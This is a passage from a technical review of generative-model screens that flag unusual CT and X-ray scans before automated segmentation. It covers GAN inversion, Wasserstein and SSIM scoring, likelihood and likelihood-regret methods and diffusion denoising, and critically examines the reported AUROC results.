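The search also uses the same w for every layer. Allowing a different w at each layer would give closer copies, but Karras and colleagues warned in 2019 that it also lets the search reproduce images that the generator could never have produced by itself. This would defeat the purpose of the screen, because the needle could appear in the copy. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (Wulff and Torralba, 2020) reported that searches can reproduce pictures from outside the training domain, although the vectors they find are unstable. The paper proposed a penalty that keeps the search close to vectors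 typical of the training data.

### AnoGAN and the case against an encoder

The idea of searching a GAN for anomalies comes from Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*. Their method, AnoGAN, learned from a million small patches of retinal scans of healthy people and looked for patches with fluid. For each new patch x, it searched for the best z in 500 steps, using the loss

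(1 − λ) Σ|x − G(z)| + λ Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

where f is an inner layer of the discriminator and λ is 0.1. The first sum compares pixels and the second compares features. The final value of the loss served as the anomaly score.

Schlegl and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which used the discriminator's score for how real the new patch looked. It got an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.89 for the search. A discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones, so it may not flag a patch with fluid in it, which is still a real image.

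Another option is an encoder, a network that converts an image into a latent vector in one pass, which is far faster than a search. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018) used an encoder and reported scoring images several hundred times faster than the only GAN-based method published before it. In an autoencoder, however, the encoder and the image-drawing network train together to copy their input, and they can become good enough at copying to reproduce things they never trained on. The anomaly then appears in the reconstruction too, so the reconstruction no longer differs from the scan there. Woodland and colleagues gave this as their reason for avoiding encoders. Schlegl and colleagues saw this effect in 2017, when an autoencoder adapted too well to anomalous patches and reached an AUROC of only 0.73.

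That comparison changed both the encoder and the way the generator was trained. The objection is weaker if the generator is trained first and kept fixed while an encoder learns to find vectors for it. If such an encoder outputs one ordinary w, it can select only from images that the generator can already draw. *f-AnoGAN* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2019), the successor to the same group's earlier method, added an encoder to a trained GAN in this way. The slow search therefore looks cautious rather than necessary for liver CT.

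### What the reconstructions look like

The 2025 model reconstructed ordinary liver slices with roughly correct anatomy, but it often replaced needles and ascites with normal liver tissue. When given a brain scan, it generated an abdomen and filled the cavity with liver-like tissue to match the brain's uniform grey. It reconstructed hips, shoulders and jaws poorly because no arrangement of abdominal organs resembles them.

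A second model, which Woodland and colleagues trained on chest X-rays, reproduced missing content more easily than new content. It could reconstruct completely black images but not scissors or surgical clips. An unusual scan made of familiar parts may therefore pass the screen. The enlarged left lobe, the most common cause of recent failures at MD Anderson, could be an example, but the 2025 study did not test whether the generator can reproduce it.

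The model also reconstructs valid scans imperfectly. Karras and colleagues found in 2019 that StyleGAN2 could recover its own generated images almost exactly, but real photographs showed clear differences even when they came from the training set. On CT, the errors were largest in bright structures. The spine and ribs are white against grey tissue, so a rib drawn a few pixels out of place leaves a large difference. Organs filled with contrast agent caused similar errors, as did tumours and calcifications, which were rarer in the training data. In 2023, the ordinary liver slice with the worst reconstruction had strongly enhanced organs beside the liver.

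A large anomaly can also distort normal tissue elsewhere in the reconstruction. The search adjusts only a single w, so changes made to match a pool of fluid may also alter the rest of the image. Woodland and colleagues list this and the generator's age as weaknesses of the method, and suggest replacing the generator with a newer type, such as a diffusion model.

The result also depends on the random seed, which determines the noise in the search. The group repeated the search with five seeds when locating needles and ascites, and the share located had a standard deviation of one to six percentage points. They used only one seed for the main detection test, so the variation in an individual scan's score is unknown. A hospital could run several searches and keep the best match, but this would take several times as much computation.

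The search is already slow. Woodland and colleagues give no time per slice, but their training figures allow a rough estimate. Training processed 25 million images in four days on eight GPUs, or about nine images per second on each GPU. If a search step takes as long as one training image, 1,000 steps take nearly two minutes, and a scan with 48 liver slices takes about an hour and a half on one GPU. The true time could easily be several times longer or shorter, because a search step saves time by not using the discriminator but loses time by handling images one at a time. Even so, the search would take far longer than the segmentation.

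## Scoring the reconstruction and locating the anomaly

The score for a slice depends on the formula used to measure the difference between the slice and its reconstruction. Woodland and colleagues tried three formulas on liver CT and got very different results from the same reconstructions.

### Three ways to compare two images

Suppose that each image has N pixels, and that xᵢ and yᵢ are their grey levels (0 to 255) at position i. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference:

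MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Because of the squaring, one pixel that is off by 100 adds as much as 100 pixels that are off by 10.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) combines the images' brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is an image's mean grey level, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two images, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that keep the division stable. Programs usually calculate SSIM in small windows and average the results. SSIM is 1 for identical images and lower for different ones, so it must be negated to serve as an anomaly score.

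The Wasserstein distance (WD) leaves position out altogether. It compares the images' intensity histograms, which record how many pixels have each grey level, and gives the average shift in grey level needed to turn one histogram into the other. If the images have equally many pixels, a program can sort each image's pixels from darkest to brightest and compare them rank by rank:

WD = (1/N) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

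where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th darkest pixel of the first image. The documentation for SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a function in a standard Python library, gives an equivalent definition as the area between the two cumulative distributions.

Images of four pixels are enough to show how the formulas differ. The SSIM values leave out the small constants.

| Original | Copy | Error in the copy | MSE | SSIM | WD |
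|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 100, 50 | 50, 100, 50, 100 | Pattern shifted by one pixel | 2,500 | −1 | 0 |
| 100, 50, 100, 50 | 75, 75, 75, 75 | Pattern blurred away | 625 | 0 | 25 |
| 100, 50, 100, 250 | 100, 50, 100, 100 | Bright pixel replaced | 5,625 | 0.29 | 37.5 |

After the shift, every pixel is off by 50, so MSE is 2,500. But both images contain two pixels at 50 and two at 100, so WD is 0. When the copy replaces a bright pixel, as the generator does with a needle, the three darkest pixels match and the brightest differs by 150, so WD is 150/4, or 37.5.

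Woodland and colleagues chose WD because it does not depend on position, so a rib drawn slightly out of place adds little to the score. MSE also penalises a smeared edge less than a sharp edge in the wrong place. *H&E to IHC virtual staining methods in breast cancer* notes that image-generating networks trained only to minimise pixel-by-pixel errors tend to produce blurry pictures for this reason. *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation* found that both SSIM and a measure derived from MSE are very sensitive to small shifts and penalise blur too little.

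WD compares only the intensity histograms of the scan and its reconstruction, so errors in different places can cancel out. If the reconstruction lacks a needle of 400 white pixels but has ribs that are 400 white pixels too large, the two histograms can match exactly. WD is never larger than the average absolute difference between corresponding pixels, and it can be far smaller. It also uses so little of the reconstruction that the scan's raw intensity histogram, with no generator, might work as well.

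### The 2022 results

Woodland and colleagues first compared the three scores in a 2022 workshop paper, published in 2023. With WD, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for slices of the wrong body region, 0.70 for needles and 0.66 for ascites. MSE did worse on all six test sets. The ascites slices came from only three scans, so that result is weak evidence by itself.

The SSIM results were erratic, with an AUROC of 0.02 for brain slices, 0.05 for head and neck, 0.16 for ascites, 0.38 for the pelvis and 0.49 for the lungs, but apparently 0.71 for needles (the paper prints "71"). An AUROC near 0 means that the score separates the groups well but in the wrong direction. Woodland and colleagues do not state whether they reversed the sign of SSIM, but the low values suggest that they did not. Reversing it would raise the AUROC to 0.98 for the brain and 0.84 for ascites, which is better than WD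 achieved. But it would lower the AUROC for needles to 0.29, with needle slices usually scoring as more normal than ordinary ones, so neither direction works for both ascites and needles.

The black background may be partly to blame, because the group restricted WD and MSE, but not SSIM, to pixels inside the body. Without its constant, the brightness part of SSIM is 0.6 for two dark areas with average brightness of 1 and 3, but above 0.999 for areas at 101 and 103. The constant reduces this effect but does not remove it. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) describes two photographs that SSIM rates as strikingly dissimilar in all the dark regions. According to *CSIM* (2024), SSIM also misses small local changes in an image with a broad, even background, and a needle is such a change. The group left SSIM out of its 2025 evaluation.

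### The 2025 test on CT

The 2025 study by Woodland and colleagues used the same approach with better test data. The ordinary slices were 17,037 slices from the 50 withheld patients. The group then chose abnormal slices by hand, with a radiologist's guidance:

- 150 slices with needles, from 39 patients scanned during liver ablation
- 150 slices with ascites, from 33 patients
- 250 slices each of the brain, the lungs, and the rest of the head and neck, all from the same 10 patients
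- 250 slices of the female pelvis, from 10 patients

Every abnormal slice clearly showed the feature or body region in question, so the test left out borderline cases such as the tip of a needle or a thin film of fluid.

For each set, a program drew an equal number of ordinary slices at random, calculated the AUROC, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the averages.

| Test set | WD, whole image | WD, body only | MSE, whole image | MSE, body only |
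|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Head and neck | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Lung | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Pelvis | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Needles | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Ascites | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Most head and neck slices got more normal whole-image scores than ordinary liver slices, probably because a head fills less of the picture. If a head covers 25,000 of the 262,144 pixels, an abdomen covers 100,000, and the generator reproduces the black surroundings perfectly, the average error inside the head must be four times as large as inside the abdomen to give the same whole-image score. Counting only the pixels inside the body removes this effect. *Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* excluded background air from its image comparisons for a similar reason.

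Woodland and colleagues report that restricting the score to the body improved the AUROC by 43% on average. Most of that gain comes from the head and neck set, where the AUROC rose by 159%. Without that set, the average gain is about 19%, and there was no significant gain for needles.

The study's headline AUROC of 0.86 is the mean of the six WD scores inside the body. The four wrong body regions average about 0.95, and the two kinds of abnormal liver scan average 0.68. The abnormal liver scans, which are near-OOD, are the harder clinical case.

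An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for a useful alarm. If the scores of ordinary and abnormal slices were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that let through 90% of ordinary slices would flag only about 27% of abnormal ones, compared with about 85% at an AUROC of 0.95.

### How far to trust these figures

The standard deviations over the 50 repetitions were at most 0.03, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Each repetition used different ordinary slices but the same abnormal ones, so the spread doesn't measure how much the result would change with new patients. For ascites, a standard formula for the error of an AUROC gives about 0.06 if each of the 33 patients with ascites and the 50 ordinary patients contributes one slice. The true uncertainty is probably closer to 0.06 than to the study's 0.02, because slices from the same patient resemble one another. The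 study's p-values for the advantage of WD over MSE have the same problem, but WD also beat MSE on all six sets in 2022, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the anomalies. All the needle scans came from one family of Siemens scanners, which supplied only 40% of the ordinary scans. Contrast agent was present in 94% of the ascites scans and 66% of the ordinary ones. The generator reconstructs strongly enhanced organs poorly, so some of the modest success with ascites may come from detecting contrast agent. Comparing only scans with contrast would settle this, but the study did not report that comparison.

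Woodland and colleagues argue that their results understate how well the method works, because some slices in the ordinary group contained tumours, calcifications or other uncommon features. A high score on these slices counted as an error even though the generator had correctly found something rare. This is a fair defence of the method as an anomaly detector, but not as a screen, because a flag on a tumour that the segmentation model outlines correctly is still a false alarm. The test labels record what each slice contains, not whether segmentation failed, so they cannot show how often such false alarms occur.

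### Why a missing needle barely changes the score

The generator could not draw needles, yet the score hardly separated slices with needles from those without. The arithmetic of averaging explains much of this. Suppose that a needle covers 400 pixels and that the copy replaces it with tissue 150 grey levels darker. If the rest of the copy is perfect and the body covers 100,000 pixels, then

WD = 400 × 150 / 100,000 = 0.6

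A copy that was one grey level too dark throughout would have a WD of 1.0. With the liver display window, one grey level is about 1.4 Hounsfield units, a difference nobody would notice. It would still add more to the score than the missing needle, which is obvious to a person.

The group's 2021 pilot gives a rough idea of the background error. Woodland and colleagues measured a WD of 1.388 between the pixel distributions of 120 real and 120 generated slices. The pilot used a weaker model, and the abstract does not give the units, so the figure shows only that ordinary errors could easily mask a value of 0.6.

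MSE also dilutes the needle, and it rises when the copy misplaces bone. The missing needle adds 400 × 150² / 100,000, or 90, to the MSE. Suppose the copy also shows a rib slightly to one side, so that bone is missing from a strip of 200 pixels and appears in another 200 where the original has none. If bone and tissue differ by 150 grey levels, these strips add another 90 to the MSE but nothing to the WD. Such errors occur in ordinary slices too.

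Ascites covers a larger area than the needle but stands out less. Fluid at 10 Hounsfield units and liver at 80 differ by about 51 grey levels. If the copy fills a 5,000-pixel pool of fluid with liver, this adds about 2.6 to the WD, over four times as much as the needle. It adds 130 to the MSE, less than one and a half times as much as the needle, because squaring gives moderate differences less weight relative to large ones. This fits the results for ascites, where MSE did no better than chance and WD did somewhat better. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) argues that reconstruction error suits prominent anomalies but stays small for subtle changes in intensity. It suggests that networks trained on artificially altered images to output an anomaly score directly may handle subtle cases better.

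Scoring smaller areas reduces the dilution. In a 128 × 128 pixel patch that contains the whole needle, the missing needle adds 400 × 150 / 16,384, or 3.7, to the WD. A screen could use the highest patch score in a slice instead of the average over the body. But ordinary errors are also more concentrated in small areas, and the highest patch score may come from a badly reconstructed rib. Woodland and colleagues used patches only to locate anomalies in slices known to contain them, so it is still unknown whether the highest patch score would detect needles better than the body average.

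The same trade-off arises between slices and scans. The study scored single slices, but a hospital has to accept or reject a whole scan. Averaging the scores of all its slices would bring back the dilution that scoring single slices was meant to avoid. Flagging the scan if any slice exceeds the threshold avoids this but causes many more false alarms. If 10% of ordinary slices exceeded the threshold independently of one another, 99% of ordinary 48-slice scans would be flagged. Errors in neighbouring slices are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 10%.

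### Finding the anomaly within a slice

To locate an anomaly, a program calculates the score for each patch and picks the patch with the highest error. Woodland and colleagues counted this as a success if the patch contained the needle, strong streaks it caused, or ascites. The table shows the success rate, averaged over five reconstructions of each slice.

| Patch width | Needles, WD | Needles, MSE | Ascites, WD | Ascites, MSE |
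|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 43% | 44% | 55% | 44% |
| 64 pixels | 41% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| 128 pixels | 70% | 35% | 93% | 86% |

The best setting, WD with 128-pixel patches, located 70% of the needles and 93% of the ascites. The group's public code, *gan_anom_detect*, defaults to MSE and 32-pixel patches, a setting that located only 44% of each.

The study does not give a chance rate to compare these percentages with. A 512-pixel image divides into 16 patches of 128 pixels, and a centered oval body of 100,000 pixels touches about 12 of them. A needle 150 pixels long would cross two or three, so a patch picked at random from those 12 would contain part of it about 20% of the time. Ascites can spread around the liver and between the loops of bowel. If it touched four to six of the 12 patches, a random patch would contain some of it between a third and a half of the time, and more often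 in severe cases. The 93% result is still well above chance, but by less than it first appears.

Large patches are also imprecise. With 0.8 mm pixels, a 128-pixel patch is about 10 cm across and covers a sixth of the body's area in the slice, while a 32-pixel patch is about 2.6 cm across. The same needle would touch roughly 6% of the small patches that overlap the body, so their 43% success rate is about seven times chance, compared with three or four times for the large patches. Counting streaks as part of the needle raises the chance rate at both sizes. A reader who wants to know exactly where to look might prefer the small patches, even though they miss the needle more often.

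WD had an advantage for needles only with the large patches, probably because a large patch can contain both the place where a bone belongs and the place where the copy shows it, so the two errors cancel. The spine is wider than a 32-pixel patch. If its edge is five pixels too far in on the copy, a small patch on that edge can lose 160 pixels of bone and gain none. At a difference of 100 grey levels, this raises the WD in that patch by about 16. A needle crossing a patch of the same size fills about 85 pixels, and losing it raises the WD by about 12, so the misplaced spine edge would score higher than the missing needle.

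*Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) notes that error maps from reconstruction methods contain many false positives of this kind because no reconstruction is accurate to the pixel. In the liver study, the wrongly flagged patches mostly showed structures that the generator also draws badly in ordinary slices. A reader can quickly dismiss a patch centred on a normal rib, but a patch centred on a tumour is harder to interpret because the segmentation model may or may not have handled the tumour well.

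### Chest radiographs

The chest X-ray model was meant to find images that do not belong in a large research archive. Woodland and colleagues trained it on 112,120 X-rays from one public collection and tested it on 2,036 from another. Here MSE did better than WD on five of the six abnormal sets.

| Test set | Images | MSE | WD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges artificially sharpened | 250 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
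| Black and white inverted | 250 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| At least half of one lung absent | 250 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Ribs digitally removed | 250 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Head not at the top | 23 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| No anatomy | 13 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The group suggests that WD did better on CT because intensities vary more there than on chest X-rays. The best score for one kind of image was not the best for the other, so a hospital would need to choose the score using its own scans. It should also use separate scans for the final test. For the X-rays, the group chose the better score using the same images on which it reported the result, which tends to overstate how well the chosen score performs.

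As expected, the method scored better at detecting added content than missing content. Six of the 13 images in the worst set were the completely black ones, which the generator could reproduce. The pattern is not perfect, since the method detected X-rays with part of a lung missing slightly better than rotated ones. Missing content is still a concern for liver CT, because surgery can remove part of the organ and the CT test had no set of scans with missing anatomy.

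### A use in explaining flags

Woodland and colleagues conclude that the StyleGAN2 version is not yet ready for clinical use. They accept that a detector trained on labelled examples might do better on needles and ascites, but argue that a hospital cannot list every anomaly in advance and that a generative model can respond to ones nobody thought of. This is the main attraction of the approach, but an AUROC of 0.68 on two anomalies the group did anticipate gives little reason to expect reliable detection of unanticipated ones that are equally small or faint.

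They see more promise in using the generative model to explain flags raised by another method. Detectors that examine the segmentation model's internal features can be fast and accurate, but they don't show a reader what is wrong with a scan. Maps of the segmentation model's uncertainty point to a location, but the model may be confident about the tissue it gets wrong. The generative model doesn't depend on that confidence, and it can show the reader a patch of the scan beside its reconstruction, with the needle in one and normal liver in the other.

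In this arrangement, the slow search for a reconstruction would run only on flagged scans. The highlighted patch is where the scan differs most from the generator's copy, but the segmentation is not necessarily wrong there. Woodland and colleagues describe the patch as the region where a model is most likely to fail, though they did not compare the patches with segmentation errors.

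## Screening with likelihoods and diffusion models

A second family of generative screens estimates how probable a scan is instead of searching for a matching image. A scan unlike the training data should get a low probability, and the estimate can take just one pass through a network. However, a generative model can assign a higher probability to images unlike its training data than to images like it. Researchers discovered this problem in 2018, and Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) still cite it in *DUO* as a reason to look for other scores.

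### The likelihood trap

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. Glow is a normalising flow, which converts an image x into a vector z of the same size through steps that can be reversed exactly. Its likelihood therefore has an exact formula:

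log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂f/∂x|

The first term is the density of z under a simple bell-shaped distribution. The second corrects for how much the conversion f stretches or squeezes space around x.

The group then scored images of the same size from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They repeated the test with CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table reports bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

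| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

The gap between clothing and digits is 1.125 bits per pixel. Over 784 pixels, this means that a model trained only on clothing rated the average digit about 2⁸⁸² times as probable as the average piece of clothing. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probabilities to the animals and vehicles.

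This can happen even in a much simpler model. Suppose that each of 784 pixels independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. That sum averages 784 for training images. For foreign images with the same mean but half the standard deviation, it averages 196, so their log-density is on average 294 higher. The image with the highest density is a uniform grey, which the training set would never contain. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise traced the effect in flows partly to the variance of the data. They had first suspected the second term of the formula, but the effect persisted in flows where that term was constant.

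*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) found the effect milder but still present in two flows with a different internal design. The effect also appears in medical images. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested Glow on six collections of medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*. The average AUROC was 0.35 when the foreign images came from other collections. For a model of COVID-19 chest images it was 0.09, which means the model nearly always assigned the foreign images a higher likelihood. A liver screen with this fault would accept the scans that should be easiest to reject, such as blank or nearly uniform ones.

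An obvious fix is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, found that this raised the AUROC for digits against clothing from 0.09 to 0.81. But the AUROC was only 0.40 when the model was trained on images of animals and vehicles and the foreign images were faces. Foreign images can have ordinary likelihoods, in which case the likelihood alone cannot separate them from familiar images.

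### Compressing the scan first

The head CT screen of Graham and colleagues, the Latent Transformer Model, estimates the probability of a compressed description of the scan instead of its voxels. It dates from 2023 and uses two networks. The first is a VQ-GAN, an autoencoder that trains against a discriminator so that its copies look realistic. The second is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A scan goes through these steps:

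1. Software aligns the head to a standard template, resamples it to 1 mm voxels and crops it to 176 × 208 × 176. It limits intensities to between −15 and 100 Hounsfield units.
2. The encoder halves each dimension four times. This leaves a grid of 11 × 13 × 11, or 1,573 positions, each standing for a cube 16 mm wide.
3. The encoder describes each position with a vector, and the program replaces this with the nearest of 256 vectors in a learned codebook. The scan is now a list of 1,573 codes.
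4. The transformer goes through the list in a fixed order and estimates the probability of each code from the codes before it.

The probability of the whole list s is the product of these conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(s) = Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, an untrained transformer that gave every code a probability of 1/256 would produce a total log-probability of about −8,723. Normal test scans averaged −5,803, or about 1 in 40 per code. Liver CT scans averaged −11,116, or about 1 in 1,200 per code, which is much less probable than under uniform guessing.

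The program also makes a map from the conditional probabilities in the sum. It puts each one back in its place on the grid and enlarges the grid by a factor of 16. Low values on the map mark the unexpected parts of the scan.

Compression saves memory and can also make likelihoods more reliable for screening. Graham and colleagues trained one transformer on the raw pixels of the clothing pictures and another on a 7 × 7 grid of codes. The pixel version wrongly assigned higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing, while the version with codes correctly ranked clothing higher. Their explanation is that fine texture dominates the likelihood of raw pixels, and that the codes discard much of it.

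### The head CT experiment

The researchers trained both networks on 687 head CT scans from a British clinical trial. They used 47 scans from a London hospital as ordinary test data, then corrupted these to imitate artefacts and processing errors, making 705 altered scans. The paper counts 15 corruptions but lists results for 14. The researchers also took up to 22 scans from each of ten classes in a public collection of other organs and modalities as far-OOD data. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from the 47 ordinary scans. The ordinary scans had a mean log-likelihood of −5,803.

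| Test set | Mean log-likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten far-OOD classes | −7,288 to −11,116 | 1.00 for each |
| Background no longer black (three levels) | −8,803 to −9,979 | 1.00 |
| Skull removed | −7,226 | 1.00 |
| Intensities reduced to 10% or 1% | −7,436 and −7,205 | 1.00 |
| Flipped front to back or top to bottom | −7,435 and −9,036 | 1.00 |
| Middle slices blanked | −7,784 | 1.00 |
| Top slices blanked | −6,382 | 0.96 |
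| Strong noise | −6,637 | 0.98 |
| Milder noise (two levels) | −5,793 and −5,796 | 0.49 |
| Flipped left to right | −5,850 | 0.55 |

The perfect far-OOD scores may partly reflect how the scans were prepared. The software aligned the head scans to a template but only resampled and cropped or padded the others, so position alone could have distinguished many of them from the heads. The failure on left-right flips is easier to excuse, because a head is nearly symmetrical. Since an abdomen is much less so, a similar screen for liver CT might detect flips better, provided its training data included no mirrored scans.

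None of the corruptions resembles ascites or a needle. Most are acquisition or software faults that affect the whole scan or a large part of it, and a small object inside an otherwise normal body is harder to detect. Because each code covers a 16 mm cube, a thin needle might change only a few of the 1,573 terms in the sum.

The trained screen also found faults that nobody had added deliberately. The three training scans it rated least probable had a failed alignment, a missing top of the brain and motion blur. So the model had not learned to accept such faults from the few bad scans in its training data.

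### Filtering before segmentation

Unlike most, the same paper also checks what a segmentation model does with the scans. Graham and colleagues trained three networks to outline bleeding in the brain and give a confidence score for each bleed they marked. Every bleed marked in the far-OOD scans is false. Yet for all three networks, the confidence scores for these false bleeds overlapped with those for real bleeds in ordinary head scans, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

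The networks' confidence helped tell real bleeds from false ones on some corrupted head scans but not others. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.87 on noisy and flipped scans, but only between 0.33 and 0.36 when the intensities were too low, where false bleeds tended to get higher confidence than real ones. Confidence was therefore informative on the mild corruptions that the likelihood missed, and the group suggests using both.

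Newer evidence is mixed on whether a segmentation model's confidence can identify out-of-distribution (OOD) scans. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a CT model that typically segmented tumours confidently but wrongly on OOD scans. But in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, a prostate MRI model's average uncertainty completely separated ordinary scans from OOD scans.

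To test the likelihood as a filter, Graham and colleagues compared each scan's log-likelihood with the number of false bleeds that the segmentation network marked on it, and found that the two were strongly related. Withholding every scan with a log-likelihood below −7,000 would have removed most of the segmentations with many false bleeds.

That cut-off would have flagged almost no ordinary scans, since it lies 4.7 standard deviations below their average. But it would also have let through some types of corruption that had an excellent AUROC. If the values within each group follow a normal distribution, only about 13% of the scans with strong noise fall below −7,000, and almost none of those with the top slices blanked. Blanking those slices may have added few false bleeds, and the test did not count missed ones, so a bleed in the blanked part of the head would have gone unreported without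 counting against either the network or the filter.

The experiment is still direct evidence that a generative screen can predict segmentation failure in addition to detecting novel scans. The evidence is limited because nearly all the failures came from artificial corruptions or scans of the wrong body part, and because the cut-off was chosen and evaluated on the same scans.

### Why the autoencoder's copies were no use

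A VQ-GAN also produces a copy of the scan, so Graham and colleagues tried using the error in the copy as a simpler score. This failed because errors for ordinary and OOD scans overlapped heavily, and some OOD classes had much smaller errors than ordinary scans. Dividing each error by the scan's mean intensity helped with the far-OOD classes but not with the corrupted head scans.

GAN inversion, which partly works on liver CT, is more restricted than the VQ-GAN autoencoder because it must generate the whole slice from a single vector, using a generator trained only on abdomens. The VQ-GAN has a separate code for each of 1,573 positions and can combine them in any way, so its decoder can place familiar codes for bone and air where no head has them. The transformer models which combinations make a plausible head, but the copying error does not use the transformer.

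A second problem is that a badly corrupted scan can be copied with very little error if it is dark. If a processing fault shrinks the intensity range from 0–1 to 0–0.01, even a completely black copy has a mean squared error of at most 0.0001.

### Likelihood regret and checking the mask

Another way around the trap is to measure how much better the model could explain a scan if it were allowed to adjust to it. The method, likelihood regret, applies to the variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, the encoder turns an image x into a distribution q over latent vectors z, and the decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. Training maximises

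L(x, q) = E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct x from vectors drawn from q. The second penalizes q for differing from a standard distribution p(z). An ordinary VAE has β = 1, while a β-VAE weights the penalty differently, usually more heavily, to encourage each latent number to control a separate feature.

To score a new scan, a program keeps the decoder fixed and searches for the q that suits this scan best. The regret is the improvement over the encoder's first answer:

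regret(x) = max over q of L(x, q) − L(x, q from the encoder)

On a familiar scan, the encoder's output should already be close to the best, so the regret is small. Suppose the search raises L from −5,000 to −4,990 for an ordinary scan, and from −3,000 to −2,800 for a simple foreign one. The foreign scan has the higher likelihood both before and after the search, but its regret is 200, compared with 10 for the ordinary scan. The subtraction cancels the higher likelihood that simple images get. Like GAN inversion, this method requires a search for every scan.

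Simon and Briassouli (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation with β-VAE and Likelihood Regret*, combined a β-VAE with a U-Net, a common segmentation network, and calculated likelihood regret for both the scan and the mask. They report excellent results on 3D scans for large shifts and competitive results for very small shifts. They check masks because the reference outlines may contain errors, so the check is most directly useful for cleaning a training set. A hospital has no reference outline for a new scan and would have to apply the check to the predicted mask.

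Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, do score predictions in this way. They train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and then estimate the likelihood of a new input x together with the prediction ŷ:

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

The added term measures how well the prediction fits the input. In principle, it could reveal an outline that leaves out part of an ordinary-looking liver, which p(x) alone cannot do. In a test on simulated fluid flow, the likelihood of the input alone was not clearly related to the prediction error. One set of inputs had the highest likelihoods but also large prediction errors. The joint likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the same task.

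Their results on medical scans were less striking. They trained a segmentation model to outline high-grade brain tumours on 190 MRI scans. They then tested on ten more brains with high-grade tumours, each shown in the familiar type of MRI and an unfamiliar one, and ten brains with low-grade tumours, sliced both in the usual direction and from the side. The AUROC was only 0.81, even though the unfamiliar MRI type and the side view were drastic changes. A simpler score from the same diffusion model did equally well.

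### Removing noise as a form of reconstruction

Diffusion models offer a way to compare a scan with a reconstruction without searching for a latent vector. Such a model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each image x with random noise ε,

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t goes from 1 to 1,000. The network learns to predict ε from the mixture. In the schedule that Graham and colleagues used in 2022, the image has a weight of about 0.62 at step 250 and the noise a weight of 0.78.

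To screen an image, the program adds noise, uses the network to remove it and compares the result with the original. With very little noise, even a foreign object remains in the result. With full noise, nothing of the image remains, and the network generates a new one at random. With an intermediate amount, the broad layout remains and the network fills in the details from what it has learned. The amount of noise therefore limits how much of the image the result can keep, and the program can change it without any retraining.

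No single noise level suits every image, so the 2022 method uses 100 levels. At each level, it measures the mean squared error and a perceptual distance, which compares features from an image classifier. It converts all 200 measurements to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary validation images, and averages them.

This method separated images of digits from images of clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.09 for Glow's likelihood. It separated house numbers from animals and vehicles with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for the likelihood and 0.38 for denoising from one fixed noise level. Images mirrored left to right remained difficult to detect, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.65.

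### From slices to whole scans

Full 3D scans are too large for this method. Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) therefore added and removed the noise in the compressed grid of a VQ-GAN (*Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*). They did this at 50 noise levels, decoded each result and compared it with the original scan at full resolution. They repeated the head CT experiment with this latent diffusion model and a retrained transformer, and varied how many times the encoder halved the scan's resolution. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

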